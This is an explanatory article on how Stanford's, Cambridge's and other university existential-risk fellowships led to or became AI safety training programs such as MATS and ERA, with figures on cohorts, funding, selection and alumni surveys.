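# How university existential-risk initiatives became AI safety training programs

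## What were the university existential-risk initiatives?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The broader term global catastrophic risk covers any civilization-wide disaster, whether or not humanity would recover. Between 2020 and 2022, students and faculty at Stanford, Cambridge and Chicago, and in Switzerland, started initiatives to draw young people into work on such risks. They did this mainly through summer fellowships, which were paid research placements with a mentor, usually lasting eight to ten weeks.

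Nearly every list of existential risks from the period included nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced AI. Each has its own profession. AI safety is technical and governance work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous outbreaks, especially deliberate or engineered ones. The initiatives ran mixed programs, in which fellows working on different risks joined the same cohort.

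The bar for an "existential" risk is high. The two Stanford professors behind the earliest of these initiatives were teaching a course on human extinction when COVID-19 closed their campus, but they did not consider the pandemic an existential threat. They thought a synthetic or engineered disease was more likely to be one, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020). Short of extinction, the worst cases in their course were those in which humanity permanently loses its science and art.

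Funders call this work field-building or capacity building. It means recruiting, training and connecting people so that a research or policy field grows. Funders also speak of a pipeline, the steps that take a newcomer from first contact through training and a first job to a lasting career in the field. The university initiatives worked on the early steps. At Cambridge, for instance, first contact could be an eight-week reading course with a 90-minute facilitated discussion each week. *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)* lists natural risks, nuclear war and climate change as the topics for the second week, and engineered pandemics for the third. The training step was a fellowship, which cost much more than a reading course.

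### Stanford: a course, then an initiative

The Stanford initiative grew out of an email that Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine who specializes in infectious disease, sent in the summer of 2017 to Paul Edwards, a scholar of climate change and nuclear war. Luby, who had never met Edwards, asked whether he would like to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards agreed within half an hour, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). They first taught the course in spring 2019 and got almost 100 students, though they had expected 40.

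According to the university's listing, THINK 65 covered the four standard risks. Stanford News described the AI risk as "malevolent uses" of AI, while the student newspaper described it as AI that is misaligned or beyond control. Each student researched one threat, first describing it and then working out how to reduce it. Much of the teaching was about why people fail to take such threats seriously. One reason is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes easily to mind. The instructors assigned fiction to counter it, since few people can picture a nuclear winter from journal articles.

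The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) followed on 15 May 2020, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Luby and Edwards led it from the Center for International Security and Cooperation, a policy research center at Stanford. A funder and a student movement with their own views about which problems matter most were also involved from the start. Luby told the student newspaper that Open Philanthropy and someone from Stanford's effective altruism group had approached him after the first run of the course. Open Philanthropy is a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good, and it steers students towards careers chosen on that basis. The president of the student group, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, helped design SERI's summer program.

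The Stanford Existential Risk Initiative (SERI) planned to launch with a speaker series and 10 to 20 undergraduate summer projects at $7,500 each, with funding from Open Philanthropy, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). It received scores of applications on nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most often, climate change. Accepting them all would have cost millions of dollars. The first program ran remotely from 22 June to 28 August 2020. SERI then consisted of around 20 undergraduates, some from the course and others from the effective altruism group.

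Climate change was, unsurprisingly, the most common topic in the first round of applications, since students had grown up with that risk. In guidance for a later round, SERI told applicants that a project had to help prevent an existential catastrophe, not just touch on one of the four risks. A study of what climate models imply about the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) was within scope, but a study of climate change and health in California was not. This requirement applied to all four risks, but it was probably hardest for climate applicants to meet, because so much ordinary climate research concerns harms well short of collapse. Applicants had under 500 words to give a research question, a method, an argument that the work would lower the risk, and their main doubts about it.

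Within a year SERI had added a conference, held in April 2021, whose speakers included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear arms treaty. It also ran reading groups, including one on biosecurity shared with Cambridge, and hosted its fellowship jointly with researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2021 it started the project that became MATS, an AI safety research training program. SERI itself has continued to cover existential risks in general. In 2025 it still offered a ten-week existential-risk fellowship, by then only to Stanford students, and its 2026 symposium covered AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear threats.

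### Cambridge, Switzerland and Chicago

Nandini Shiralkar founded the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in April 2021 as a project at the University of Cambridge. Students ran some of its activities themselves and ran the fellowship with full-time organizers.

The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) was a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland rather than any one university. Its stated aim was to engage "students, researchers and professors" in reducing global catastrophic risks, as quoted in the EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative*. It ran an eight-week fellowship. For 2023, CHERI chose Geneva as the location and prioritized fellows interested in governance because of its ties to policy organizations there.

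The Chicago group had a narrower scope than the others. It began as the Chicago School of Existential Risk, which offered undergraduates and graduate students a 12-week fellowship on two of the four risks, AI and biosecurity. It later became the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab. XLab told applicants that fellows worked alone or in teams, with an expert mentor and a staff member to help shape the project, and produced anything from a literature review to a full paper.

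A fifth organization with a similar name, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), did no training of its own. Andrew Critch founded the charity in 2017 to give university research groups free services and support, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. It also handled a good deal of the money. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant for the stipends of SERI's summer fellows went to BERI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, as did the grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* reports that Chicago's support in 2025 came as two grants, one to the university and one to BERI.

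### One mixed fellowship, step by step: CERI in 2022

CERI's 2022 fellowship ran in person in Cambridge for ten weeks between July and September. Anyone could apply by 3 April, but CERI thought the program would best suit students and people early in their careers, and it particularly encouraged undergraduates. Projects could be in any discipline, including technical, philosophical and policy work, as long as they bore directly on existential risk. CERI said an "incredibly successful" project would slightly reduce the chance of extinction, permanent collapse or a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

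Applicants first answered essay questions, which counted for most of the decision. Those who passed had a short interview. CERI judged applicants on how much they could contribute to existential-risk research and how strongly they wanted to reduce the risks.

About 650 people applied for 24 places in the fellowship, according to a reader's comment on the announcement introducing ERA, the nonprofit that took over the fellowship in December 2022. An organizer who replied to the discussion did not correct the figure, and it fits CERI's plan to accept 20 to 30 fellows. The reader was mainly complaining about the length of the application, since some people had spent more than five hours on it and then heard nothing about what was missing. The organizer replied that the application was long on purpose, partly to make applicants explore the field and organize their thoughts, and that several had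 said they learned something from it. Another applicant agreed, having spent hours reading the research agendas of different fields to find a real gap. On this view, the application also served as outreach to the roughly 600 people who never got a place.

Applicants also had to choose a stream. CERI had one each for AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk and extreme climate change, and a "miscellaneous and meta" stream for other subjects, such as space governance, forecasting and the history of social movements. For the four named risks, CERI had already gathered a pool of mentors and could begin matching while it was still reading applications. Applicants to the miscellaneous stream had to name one or more possible mentors themselves, which made it harder to enter for undergraduates without contacts.

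Fellows settled on a project and met their mentor weekly. Mentors received £40 an hour, according to CERI's *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship*. Fellows received £5,600 (about $7,400 at the time), a free room in a Cambridge college, food, travel and a desk in a shared office in the center of town. They could also join a group project, attend talks by experts and go on trips to Oxford and London. The next year's program, run by ERA, was two weeks shorter and still covered a mix of risks. ERA asked fellows for a research abstract at the end of the first week, a presentation in the fifth, and a symposium talk and a finished piece of work in the eighth. It also had a research manager for each risk, who met fellows weekly alongside the mentor.

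More than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates. The summer ended with a symposium on 5 September, and CERI's published list of talks is the best record of how the cohort divided. It names 21 fellows, so a few of the 24 may be missing.

| Stream | Fellows | One of the projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6 | Surprising generalization behavior in neural networks |
| Biosecurity | 6 | Screening DNA orders so that nobody can build a dangerous pathogen |
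| Nuclear | 4 | The risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan |
| Extreme climate change | 2 | Catastrophic risks connected with research on solar geoengineering |
| Miscellaneous and meta | 3 | Institutions for governing space |

AI was not the dominant topic, though the organizers had expected it to have a larger share. CERI had forecast around 10 fellows in its call for the AI stream. Some fellows outside the AI stream also worked on AI. Peter Rautenbach, a nuclear fellow, studied machine learning in nuclear command systems, and a fellow in the miscellaneous stream worked on cooperation and conflict between AI systems.

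Some of the work had an audience beyond the symposium. Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney compared ways for DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, from checking against lists of known pathogens to using machine learning to predict what a sequence does. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which supplied their mentor, reported that they produced a policy briefing and were preparing a review paper. Rautenbach warned in a report that flaws in machine learning could worsen the old problem of false alarms in early-warning systems, in ways that are hard to detect. CERI explained in a footnote to the list of talks that the summer was less about the direct effect of the research than about training the fellows, who might go on to more useful careers as a result.

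### Why put several risks in one program?

The organizers mostly took the mix of risks for granted, so their reasons have to be inferred from what they wrote and said in passing. The clearest reason is that they started from an outcome they wanted to prevent rather than from a particular subject. Someone who wants to prevent extinction or permanent collapse has no reason to care whether a virus or a missile causes it. Jeyapragasan described SERI's concerns this way, saying they followed from wanting the long-run future to go well.

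Luby and Edwards also believed that a university could teach the four threats together, because all four require people to reason about improbable events of enormous consequence, which they find very hard. Their backgrounds suited this broad approach, since between them they covered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, and neither was an AI researcher.

The field was also tiny. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended SERI to donors. Its *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* argued that few organizations worked on these risks and that SERI could help build an academic discipline around them, which other leading universities might then copy. Pooling also has practical benefits when numbers are small. Two climate fellows are too few for their own cohort, but they can join a cohort of 24 and share its office, speakers and trips. Cross-risk projects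 such as Rautenbach's are also easier to start where people from both fields have lunch together.

The fellows' age was another reason, though a limited one, to cover several risks in one program. CERI presented its summer as a chance for people to test their fit for existential-risk research, and an undergraduate has usually not settled on a field. But a CERI fellow picked a stream on the application form and spent ten weeks on one project within it, so fellows could meet people who worked on other risks but could not try that work themselves.

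None of this was evidence that mixed programs trained people better than specialized ones would have. Founders Pledge conceded that SERI's effects would be slow, diffuse and hard to measure, since an undergraduate who became interested in 2021 might not be in a position to change anything for many years. The rationale for combining the risks in one program could also lead organizers to specialize. Organizers who judge every project by how much it lowers the chance of existential catastrophe are comparing all four risks by the same measure. If they come to believe that one risk far outweighs the rest, they should, by that measure, give it the places in their programs.

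## How did Stanford's initiative lead to MATS?

In late 2021, SERI started a second program, MATS, only for people who wanted to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. MATS has since grown far larger than SERI, but SERI's own fellowship still has places for nuclear, climate and biosecurity projects as well as AI. This is branching, in which a general initiative adds a specialized program, rather than conversion, in which an existing mixed program drops its other risks. The difference matters for any count of what the other fields lost, because only a conversion closes places that a nuclear or climate student could have had.

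### From one mentor to a hundred

MATS first stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars. In December 2021 SERI reported that it had spent six weeks on a "work trial" for the program, which was meant to increase the number of people working on alignment theory. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the only mentor. At the end, each participant chose a piece of existing research from Hubinger's list and wrote a post explaining and extending it. SERI expected 10 to 15 posts. The program's funder, Open Philanthropy, also treated MATS as an AI program from the beginning, listing its first grants for MATS under risks from advanced AI.

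Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, was one of the first participants. He told the podcast *Into AI Safety* that the pilot ended up with five people, who had all taken an online AI safety course run by an effective altruism group in Cambridge. They spent about two months on research projects after a part-time online reading group. If everyone in the trial wrote one post, as SERI planned, at least half of them did not go on to the research stage.

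MATS now lists Kidd and Christian Smith as its co-founders, but by Kidd's account, Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop ran the pilot. Kidd, then a doctoral student in physics in Australia, met the organizers in Berkeley and told them how he would have run it, and they invited him to help with the next cohort. Zhang left to help start the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Warlop left somewhat later. Smith, who had studied particle physics at Stanford, joined as Kidd's co-director. It is fair to call Kidd and Smith co-founders of the independent organization, but Zhang and Warlop have the better claim to having founded the SERI program.

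The second cohort, of 30 people, met in Berkeley in summer 2022. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Zhang, 2022) announced six mentors for it. That October, *SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) invited applications for a third cohort, for which SERI listed 17 mentors.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| 1st, winter 2021–22 | 5 | 1 |
| 2nd, summer 2022 | 30 | 6 in the announcement |
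| 3rd, winter 2022–23 | funding for 60 | 17 in the announcement |
| 5th, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 |
| 10th, summer 2026 | 120 | 100 |

The figures for the fifth cohort come from MATS's retrospective on that winter. Those for the tenth cohort, the largest so far, come from MATS's *Summer 2026*. In its call for applicants for that summer, MATS reported a total of 446 fellows over the previous four years.

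MATS dropped the SERI name between the summer of 2023, when its call for applicants still had "SERI MATS" in the title, and its retrospective on the following winter's program, which used "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars". No single date marks its independence, but judging by its grants, it probably became a separate organization in late 2023 or the first half of 2024. For the fourth cohort, in summer 2023, Open Philanthropy paid another charity to support what it still described as SERI's program. For the sixth and seventh, which began in summer 2024, Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research MATS Program 6.0 7.0* records grants directly to MATS Research. MATS now has around 70 staff, and Kidd gives its full name as Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security Research.

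### How the training changed

Fellows in the third MATS cohort began with six weeks of online training and then did research with a mentor. Some fellows from a Berkeley cohort could continue in London, where the AI company Conjecture provided office space. In 2022 SERI wanted applicants whose understanding of the field matched that of someone who had finished the Cambridge course, so MATS was already a second step in training.

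By 2026 fellows went straight into research. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the autumn cohort worked full time for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, mostly in Berkeley or London. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager weekly. They usually write a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium. In the Anthropic mentor group, researchers pitch projects at the start, fellows try some for about a week, and from the second week each fellow works with the person who pitched their project. Afterwards fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted about 80% of those who applied.

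Kidd chose the second cohort's mentors himself, mostly people whose writing had influenced him or who worked in the same Berkeley offices. When the program got funding for 60 fellows, he decided that picking mentors this way was an arbitrary way to shape a young field. He set up a committee of experienced AI safety researchers, deliberately including the kind of experts Open Philanthropy consulted on its grants. The committee advises on mentors, and the mentors choose the fellows. For one summer cohort, 275 people applied to be mentors, and MATS turned down about 80% of them.

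This "chain of trust", as Kidd calls it, also helps explain why MATS did not drift back towards SERI's other subjects. AI safety experts picked AI safety researchers, who picked fellows to work on the researchers' own questions.

Within AI, however, the range of subjects widened. The 2021 pilot covered only alignment theory. The autumn 2026 cohort had seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, founding and field-building, and biosecurity. The last two were new. That cohort was MATS's first in autumn, part of a move from two fellowships a year to three. The winter 2027 cohort will last 12 weeks and pay $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in the autumn. Kidd has named Washington DC as a third location, although the calls for both cohorts listed only Berkeley and London as main locations.

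Getting into MATS has become much harder. Kidd once put the acceptance rate at about 15%. For summer 2026 it was closer to 5%, based on *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis that appears to come from MATS staff. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short and scored the rest. About 600 reached the final stage, where mentors ranked them, and MATS made about 120 offers. For empirical research, research skills made up 50% of an applicant's score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%.

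### What the alumni surveys found

MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four cohorts in 2024 and published the results that September as *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*. Of the respondents, 78% described themselves as working on AI alignment: 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. Since joining MATS, 68% had published alignment research, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. More respondents rated peers (82%) than mentors (72%) as a major source of the program's value.

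Only 72 of about 157 alumni (46%) answered. The true share working on alignment would be 36% if none of the others did and 90% if all of them did. It is probably nearer the top of that range, because MATS later reported that 80% of everyone who finished before 2025 was working on AI safety or security. It also reported that 10% had co-founded an organization in the field.

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, got 123 responses, mostly from recent cohorts. The analysis, also unsigned and apparently internal, gives no response rate and says that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. Its employment figures are hard to use. In one group of 18, it counts 94% at AI safety organizations and 100% at frontier labs, so the categories must overlap. Asked how MATS had helped, respondents mentioned better skills 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections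 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times.

Alumni surveys cannot establish a program's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what its fellows would have done anyway. This is mainly because a résumé or a reference can help one applicant beat another to a job without adding anyone to the field. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, audited 17 programs, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. She argues that a job placement makes the field larger only if the fellow would not have got there without the program and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Alumni can guess whether the first condition holds, but they can hardly know whether the second does.

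Thomas-Walters thought MATS more open than most of the programs. She was most struck by MATS's own finding that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered alignment research without MATS, in which case the surveys mostly measure whom MATS selects. This worry is reasonable, but the figure is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because someone who would take part unpaid still wants the mentor, the office and the other fellows, and might have given up on alignment research without them.

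The strongest claim in the 2024 survey has a similar weakness. MATS reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, but the combined figure doesn't show how many said "probably." Some individual cases are more persuasive. For example, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, would not exist without MATS.

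Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, even if some would have entered the field anyway. It deliberately picks the strongest applicants, though weaker ones might gain more. This aim is coherent, but measuring success also requires comparing participants with similar people who did not get in. The survey has only self-reports on this point, in which 10% of alumni said that MATS brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% said by one to six months.

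Thomas-Walters proposes using old application scores to compare applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it, looking at who was working full time on AI safety 18 months later. If the two groups were about equally promising when they applied, a later difference between them would be mostly due to the program.

MATS's selection data give some support to that assumption. Across three cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Results on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but had almost no relation to how well fellows did. The data suggest that the last applicants admitted and the first ones rejected were often about equally strong. They do not prove that selection is random, because mentors rate only the people MATS admits, and correlations are weaker in such a narrow group.

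One objection is that most of a program's value may come from a few outstanding fellows, who are nowhere near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters answers that those are the people most likely to have succeeded anyway. Kidd mostly objected to another commenter's proposal that MATS admit some applicants at random. He said that every cohort matters if very powerful AI is only a few years away, and that mentors, who are volunteers, would not accept fellows they had not chosen. Neither point applies to a study of past applicants. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail, but it has not published the results.

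The two surveys' published results also don't show which field alumni would have entered without MATS, and this gap matters more for the other risk fields. A physicist who might otherwise have gone into nuclear policy and a programmer who had wanted to work on AI since school each count as one person in alignment.

### SERI after 2021

SERI continued to cover its original range of existential risks. According to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*, its summer 2026 program paid $8,000 for ten weeks of full-time research on campus. The risks it listed were nuclear war, pandemics, hostile or uncontrolled AI, and climate change and other environmental damage severe enough to threaten civilization. Projects could be technical, political or philosophical. Fellows had a mentor, weekly seminars and a desk, and finished with a poster and a presentation. SERI also held symposia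 in 2025 and 2026.

If anything, SERI's definition had become looser. In 2026 it used "existential risks" and "global catastrophic risks" interchangeably for risks that could cause civilization to collapse. In its early guidance, SERI had asked applicants to show that a project would help prevent an existential catastrophe. A student working on nuclear or climate risks would probably have found it easier to fit a project to the 2026 wording.

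The call is good evidence of what SERI was willing to fund, but it doesn't show what students proposed. AI may well have become the most popular subject, as climate change was in 2020. If so, that would be a change in demand rather than a decision by the organizers to exclude other subjects.

MATS is now much larger than SERI's fellowship. Stanford's application site showed 164 active applications for SERI's 2026 fellowship, less than a tenth of the number MATS received for the same summer. SERI's first summer had about 20 undergraduates, and MATS's tenth cohort had six times as many fellows. MATS also paid more, with an autumn stipend of about $11,500 over ten weeks, plus housing, meals and a computing budget.

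MATS and SERI also recruit from different groups. MATS accepts adults of any nationality and some remote participants, and 60% of the alumni in its 2024 survey had a master's degree or a doctorate. SERI takes only Stanford students, many of them undergraduates, so MATS probably did not grow mainly by taking SERI's fellows. It might still have taken up the time and ambition of the people around SERI, since there is no sign that they built anything comparable for pandemics, nuclear war or climate change.

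A Stanford student who wanted to spend a summer on nuclear risk therefore had much the same opportunity in 2026 as in 2020, with a slightly larger stipend. Students elsewhere could not apply for SERI's mixed fellowship, but those interested in AI could apply to MATS.

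## Why did the Cambridge fellowship drop every risk except AI?

Stanford started MATS alongside its mixed fellowship, while the Cambridge organizers narrowed their existing one to AI. In summer 2023 the Cambridge fellowship had 31 fellows working on AI, biosecurity, climate change, nuclear weapons and topics spanning them. In March 2024 ERA, the nonprofit that ran it, invited applications only for AI safety and governance, and that summer it took 28 fellows. Since the fellowship stayed about the same size, places that had gone to fellows working on other risks went to AI fellows instead.

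ERA said it dropped the other risks because its strengths were in AI. Two of its former research managers publicly disputed most of this explanation, although one of them tentatively supported the switch because young researchers could find more jobs in AI safety.

### From CERI to ERA:AI

In December 2022, Nandini Shiralkar moved the fellowship out of CERI and into a new organization, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA). Its mission was still to make an existential catastrophe less likely, and nothing suggested a turn to AI. Shiralkar wanted an organization that could concentrate on the fellowship, and to spend less time distinguishing CERI from SERI, CHERI and BERI. The organizers left Cambridge out of the new name in case they later wanted to run programs elsewhere.

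The next summer's program covered as many risks as before. *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (Shiralkar, 2023) lists one research manager each for biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and miscellaneous topics, and two for AI. Moritz von Knebel, who managed AI governance, and Gideon Futerman, who managed climate change, became the two critics of the switch to AI.

Students were still interested in the other risks. According to ERA's *Hiring Retrospective*, the 2023 fellowship drew 167 applications in AI governance, 127 in technical AI safety, 100 in climate change, 96 in biosecurity, 86 in the miscellaneous stream and 51 in nuclear risk. The two AI streams received 47% of applications. ERA had planned for about 20 fellows, three or four in each of the six areas, and took more because so many applications were good.

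ERA did not publish how many fellows each area got, but Futerman later counted five in climate change. That is 5% of climate applicants, which matches the acceptance rate for the whole program. If the other areas had similar acceptance rates, roughly 15 of the 31 fellows worked on AI and 16 on everything else. On that estimate, the switch to AI eliminated about 16 non-AI places a summer.

In August 2023, while this cohort was in Cambridge, ERA published its theory of change. It expected that if it recruited promising people, trained them, introduced them to experts and supported them while they tried out research, more of them would choose careers in existential-risk research and stay in them. ERA rated its confidence in each assumption. It was highly confident that young researchers wanted such a fellowship, but had low confidence that fellows would stay in the field afterwards, mainly because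 it lacked evidence. From personal contact and "rough googling," it guessed that about 80% of alumni were still doing relevant work and about 60% were doing research.

Hardly any of this reasoning depends on which risk a fellow studies. Replacing "existential risk" with "AI safety" throughout would leave the program the same, which may be why ERA could change its scope so quickly. ERA asked readers whether it should train generalists or specialists, and what kind of specialist training would make sense for existential risk. It didn't suggest that it was leaning towards AI. Seven months later it had chosen to specialize, and by its 2025 call it had rewritten its mission as reducing "the probability of catastrophic outcomes caused by AI."

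In a note near the end of the 2024 announcement, ERA wrote that it wanted to direct its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology," and suggested that people interested in other risks apply to the University of Chicago's summer fellowship. A commenter mentioned CHERI, the Swiss program, as another option. The biographies in ERA's *Our Fellows* show eight people in technical AI safety, nine in AI governance and eleven in technical governance, which covers the tools regulators would need, such as ways to audit models or secure data centers. Only one project, on governing AI tools for biology in the Global South, had a clear connection to another of the old risks.

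| Cohort | Scope | Length | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | Any existential risk | 10 weeks | 24 places |
| Summer 2023 | Any existential risk | 8 weeks | 31 |
| Summer 2024 | AI | 8 weeks | 28 |
| Summer 2026 | AI | 10 weeks | 24 |
| Winter 2027 | AI | 10 weeks | 30–35 planned |

ERA has kept the same three AI tracks since 2024. The winter 2027 program runs from 18 January to 26 March and pays £10,000. Each track usually has 8 to 12 fellows, according to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The best fellows can stay on in funded positions for six months or more. According to ERA's *Careers*, ERA has grown from one AI fellowship a year in 2025 to at least five programs a year. These include an AI security residency and a separate AIxBio fellowship, which brings back biosecurity.

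ERA now reports that it has supported more than 200 researchers. A little over 60 of them had taken part by the end of summer 2023, so about 70% came after the switch to AI.

### Was Cambridge especially suited to AI?

Von Knebel began the argument under the 2024 announcement by asking why the fellowship was dropping every other risk now, when AI had already been an increasingly capable emerging technology in 2023. He had run the AI governance stream, so his objection was hardly a defense of his own subject.

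ERA replied that it had based the decision mostly on its "comparative advantage" and track record. Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the Krueger AI Safety Lab in the engineering department, and at CSER, the university's existential-risk center. The fellowship also shared its office with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and several independent projects. ERA could therefore easily find mentors and research managers who knew AI.

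Von Knebel answered that most of this had been in place for years, so it could not explain a change in 2024. He added that if a good partner nearby was a reason to choose a subject, CSER's presence was a reason to cover many risks. Futerman thought Cambridge's real advantage over other cities was its habit of collaborating across risks, and that London might be a better place for a program only on AI, since it had one of the world's largest concentrations of AI governance experts.

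The records of the 2023 program mostly support the critics. Only about a quarter of the speaker events ERA listed for that summer dealt with AI. Paul Edwards, who had taught Stanford's course on human extinction, spoke on climate change, and Rose Gottemoeller spoke on negotiation. CSER researchers took part in ten of the events, but nobody on the list spoke for the Leverhulme Centre or the Krueger lab. The list is not neutral, because Futerman helped write it up and ERA had found speakers through its staff's own networks. Still, it shows that the fellowship had depended much more on the existential-risk center than on the AI groups.

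The mentors are a more direct test of ERA's claim, and they also count against it. ERA's *2024 Mentors* lists 16 people. Two worked or studied at Cambridge, and a third, based at Oxford, was also affiliated with CSER and the Krueger lab. The others were at places such as MIT, University College London and the evaluation group METR. Distance probably mattered little, since ERA now describes mentors as outside experts who talk to their fellow on a call for an hour a week.

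Cambridge's AI community contributed more to the fellowship as a source of fellows. Three of the eight technical fellows in 2024 were interns at the Krueger lab, and several governance fellows had studied at the university. This gives ERA's argument some support, since a program benefits from having strong applicants and a busy office nearby. But in 2023, when the fellowship still covered every risk, ERA received 294 AI applications from many countries, so it could already fill as many AI places as it liked.

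### What do four alumni stories out of six show?

ERA called the success of its alumni the "more crucial factor." Of the six alumni stories it had published the previous October, four were about fellows who had continued with AI safety projects. ERA thought the stories showed that people early in their careers had an unusual chance to make a difference in AI organizations, and that this would be harder in established fields such as nuclear policy or climate change. It did not take the larger number of AI stories as a criticism of the other fellows.

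The stories cannot support this conclusion. When ERA published the six stories, it said they were meant to help applicants judge whether the program would suit them, and warned that they were not a representative sample. ERA also said it was evaluating its impact separately and might publish the results, but it cited no such results when it defended the switch.

Even a fair sample of six success stories, four of them from AI, would show only what share of the successes came from AI. ERA needed to know what share of its AI fellows had succeeded, compared with the same share for the other risks. If a program had 40 AI fellows and 20 others, and half of each group succeeded, there would be 20 successes in AI and 10 elsewhere. Two-thirds of the success stories would then be about AI, even though both groups had the same success rate. Von Knebel made this objection, recalling that there had been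 many more AI fellows.

He may have overstated the difference in numbers. CERI's list of talks from 2022 has 6 AI fellows out of 21, and AI probably had about half the places in 2023, so a reasonable guess is that AI fellows made up around 40% of the two years' total. At that share, six fellows picked at random would include at least four AI fellows about 18% of the time, and if the share were half, 34% of the time. Six cases are too few to tell a real difference from luck.

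Von Knebel thought seniority was a bigger problem. As he remembered it, the AI fellows were considerably more senior on average, and some had several years of work experience. Fellows who have finished their studies can take a job in September, when undergraduates have to return to class. If, hypothetically, 80% of graduates and 20% of students found relevant work within a year, whichever risk they studied, a group with a larger share of graduates would have a higher placement rate.

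| Group | Graduates | Students | Found relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 AI fellows | 20 | 10 | 16 + 2 = 18 |
| 30 other fellows | 10 | 20 | 8 + 4 = 12 |

The AI group has a success rate of 60% and the other group 40%, although working on AI helped nobody. To find out whether AI fellows did better, ERA would have had to compare graduates with graduates and students with students. For some risks, it had almost nobody to compare. Futerman counted seven climate fellows in the program's history. Five had taken part in 2023, and he estimated that only three of those five had been free to take a job for more than three months.

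ERA's choice of measure also favored AI. ERA counted fellows who were "engaged in AI safety projects," so a nuclear fellow who continued to work on nuclear risk did not count, however well the work went. The two stories that ERA did not count were not failures. Sarah Weiler, a nuclear fellow in 2022, had since been invited to join a nuclear-risk project with staff from CSER and another research group, and thought this would almost certainly not have happened without the fellowship. The sixth fellow wanted to work on catastrophic climate risk.

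Even by ERA's measure, the other streams may have done as well as AI. Futerman wrote that 75% of the 2022 fellows in one non-AI area, which he did not name, were already working on AI risk or had PhD offers to do so. He thought the rate was similar among the AI fellows. The unnamed area was probably nuclear risk, which had four fellows and was the only stream on the list of talks whose size fits that percentage.

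The other streams were apparently producing AI researchers too, which undermines ERA's case for closing them. It also weakens the case for keeping them, because a nuclear stream whose fellows mostly leave for AI does little for nuclear policy. ERA's selection process may have contributed to these moves. One of its organizers said that some people were turned down in the area that interested them more, then got in through the one where they had experience.

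### Would AI fellows have found jobs anyway?

Futerman rejected the comparison of alumni but accepted a related argument, that there were more jobs and internships for talented junior people in AI safety and governance than in existential-risk work on some of the other subjects. A fellowship can train an excellent researcher on nuclear winter and still achieve little if nobody will hire that person to study it. He thought this favored the switch on balance, though he was far from sure.

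He doubted how much difference the AI fellowships made. Many AI fellows might have found the same jobs without ERA, as a few rejected applicants more or less had, or might have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to people almost as good. The other streams had more fellows from outside the existential-risk community, who were less likely to have found such work on their own. For climate change, this was partly because of Futerman's own outreach. In March 2023, for example, he advertised the fellowship on a geoengineering mailing list.

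A job count can therefore favor the wrong program. Suppose eight of ten AI fellows find work in their field, but six would have done so anyway. The fellowship has added two people. If four of ten climate fellows find work in theirs, but just one would have without the program, it has added three. These figures are invented too, and the real ones could easily favor AI. Futerman expected the results to vary more in the other fields.

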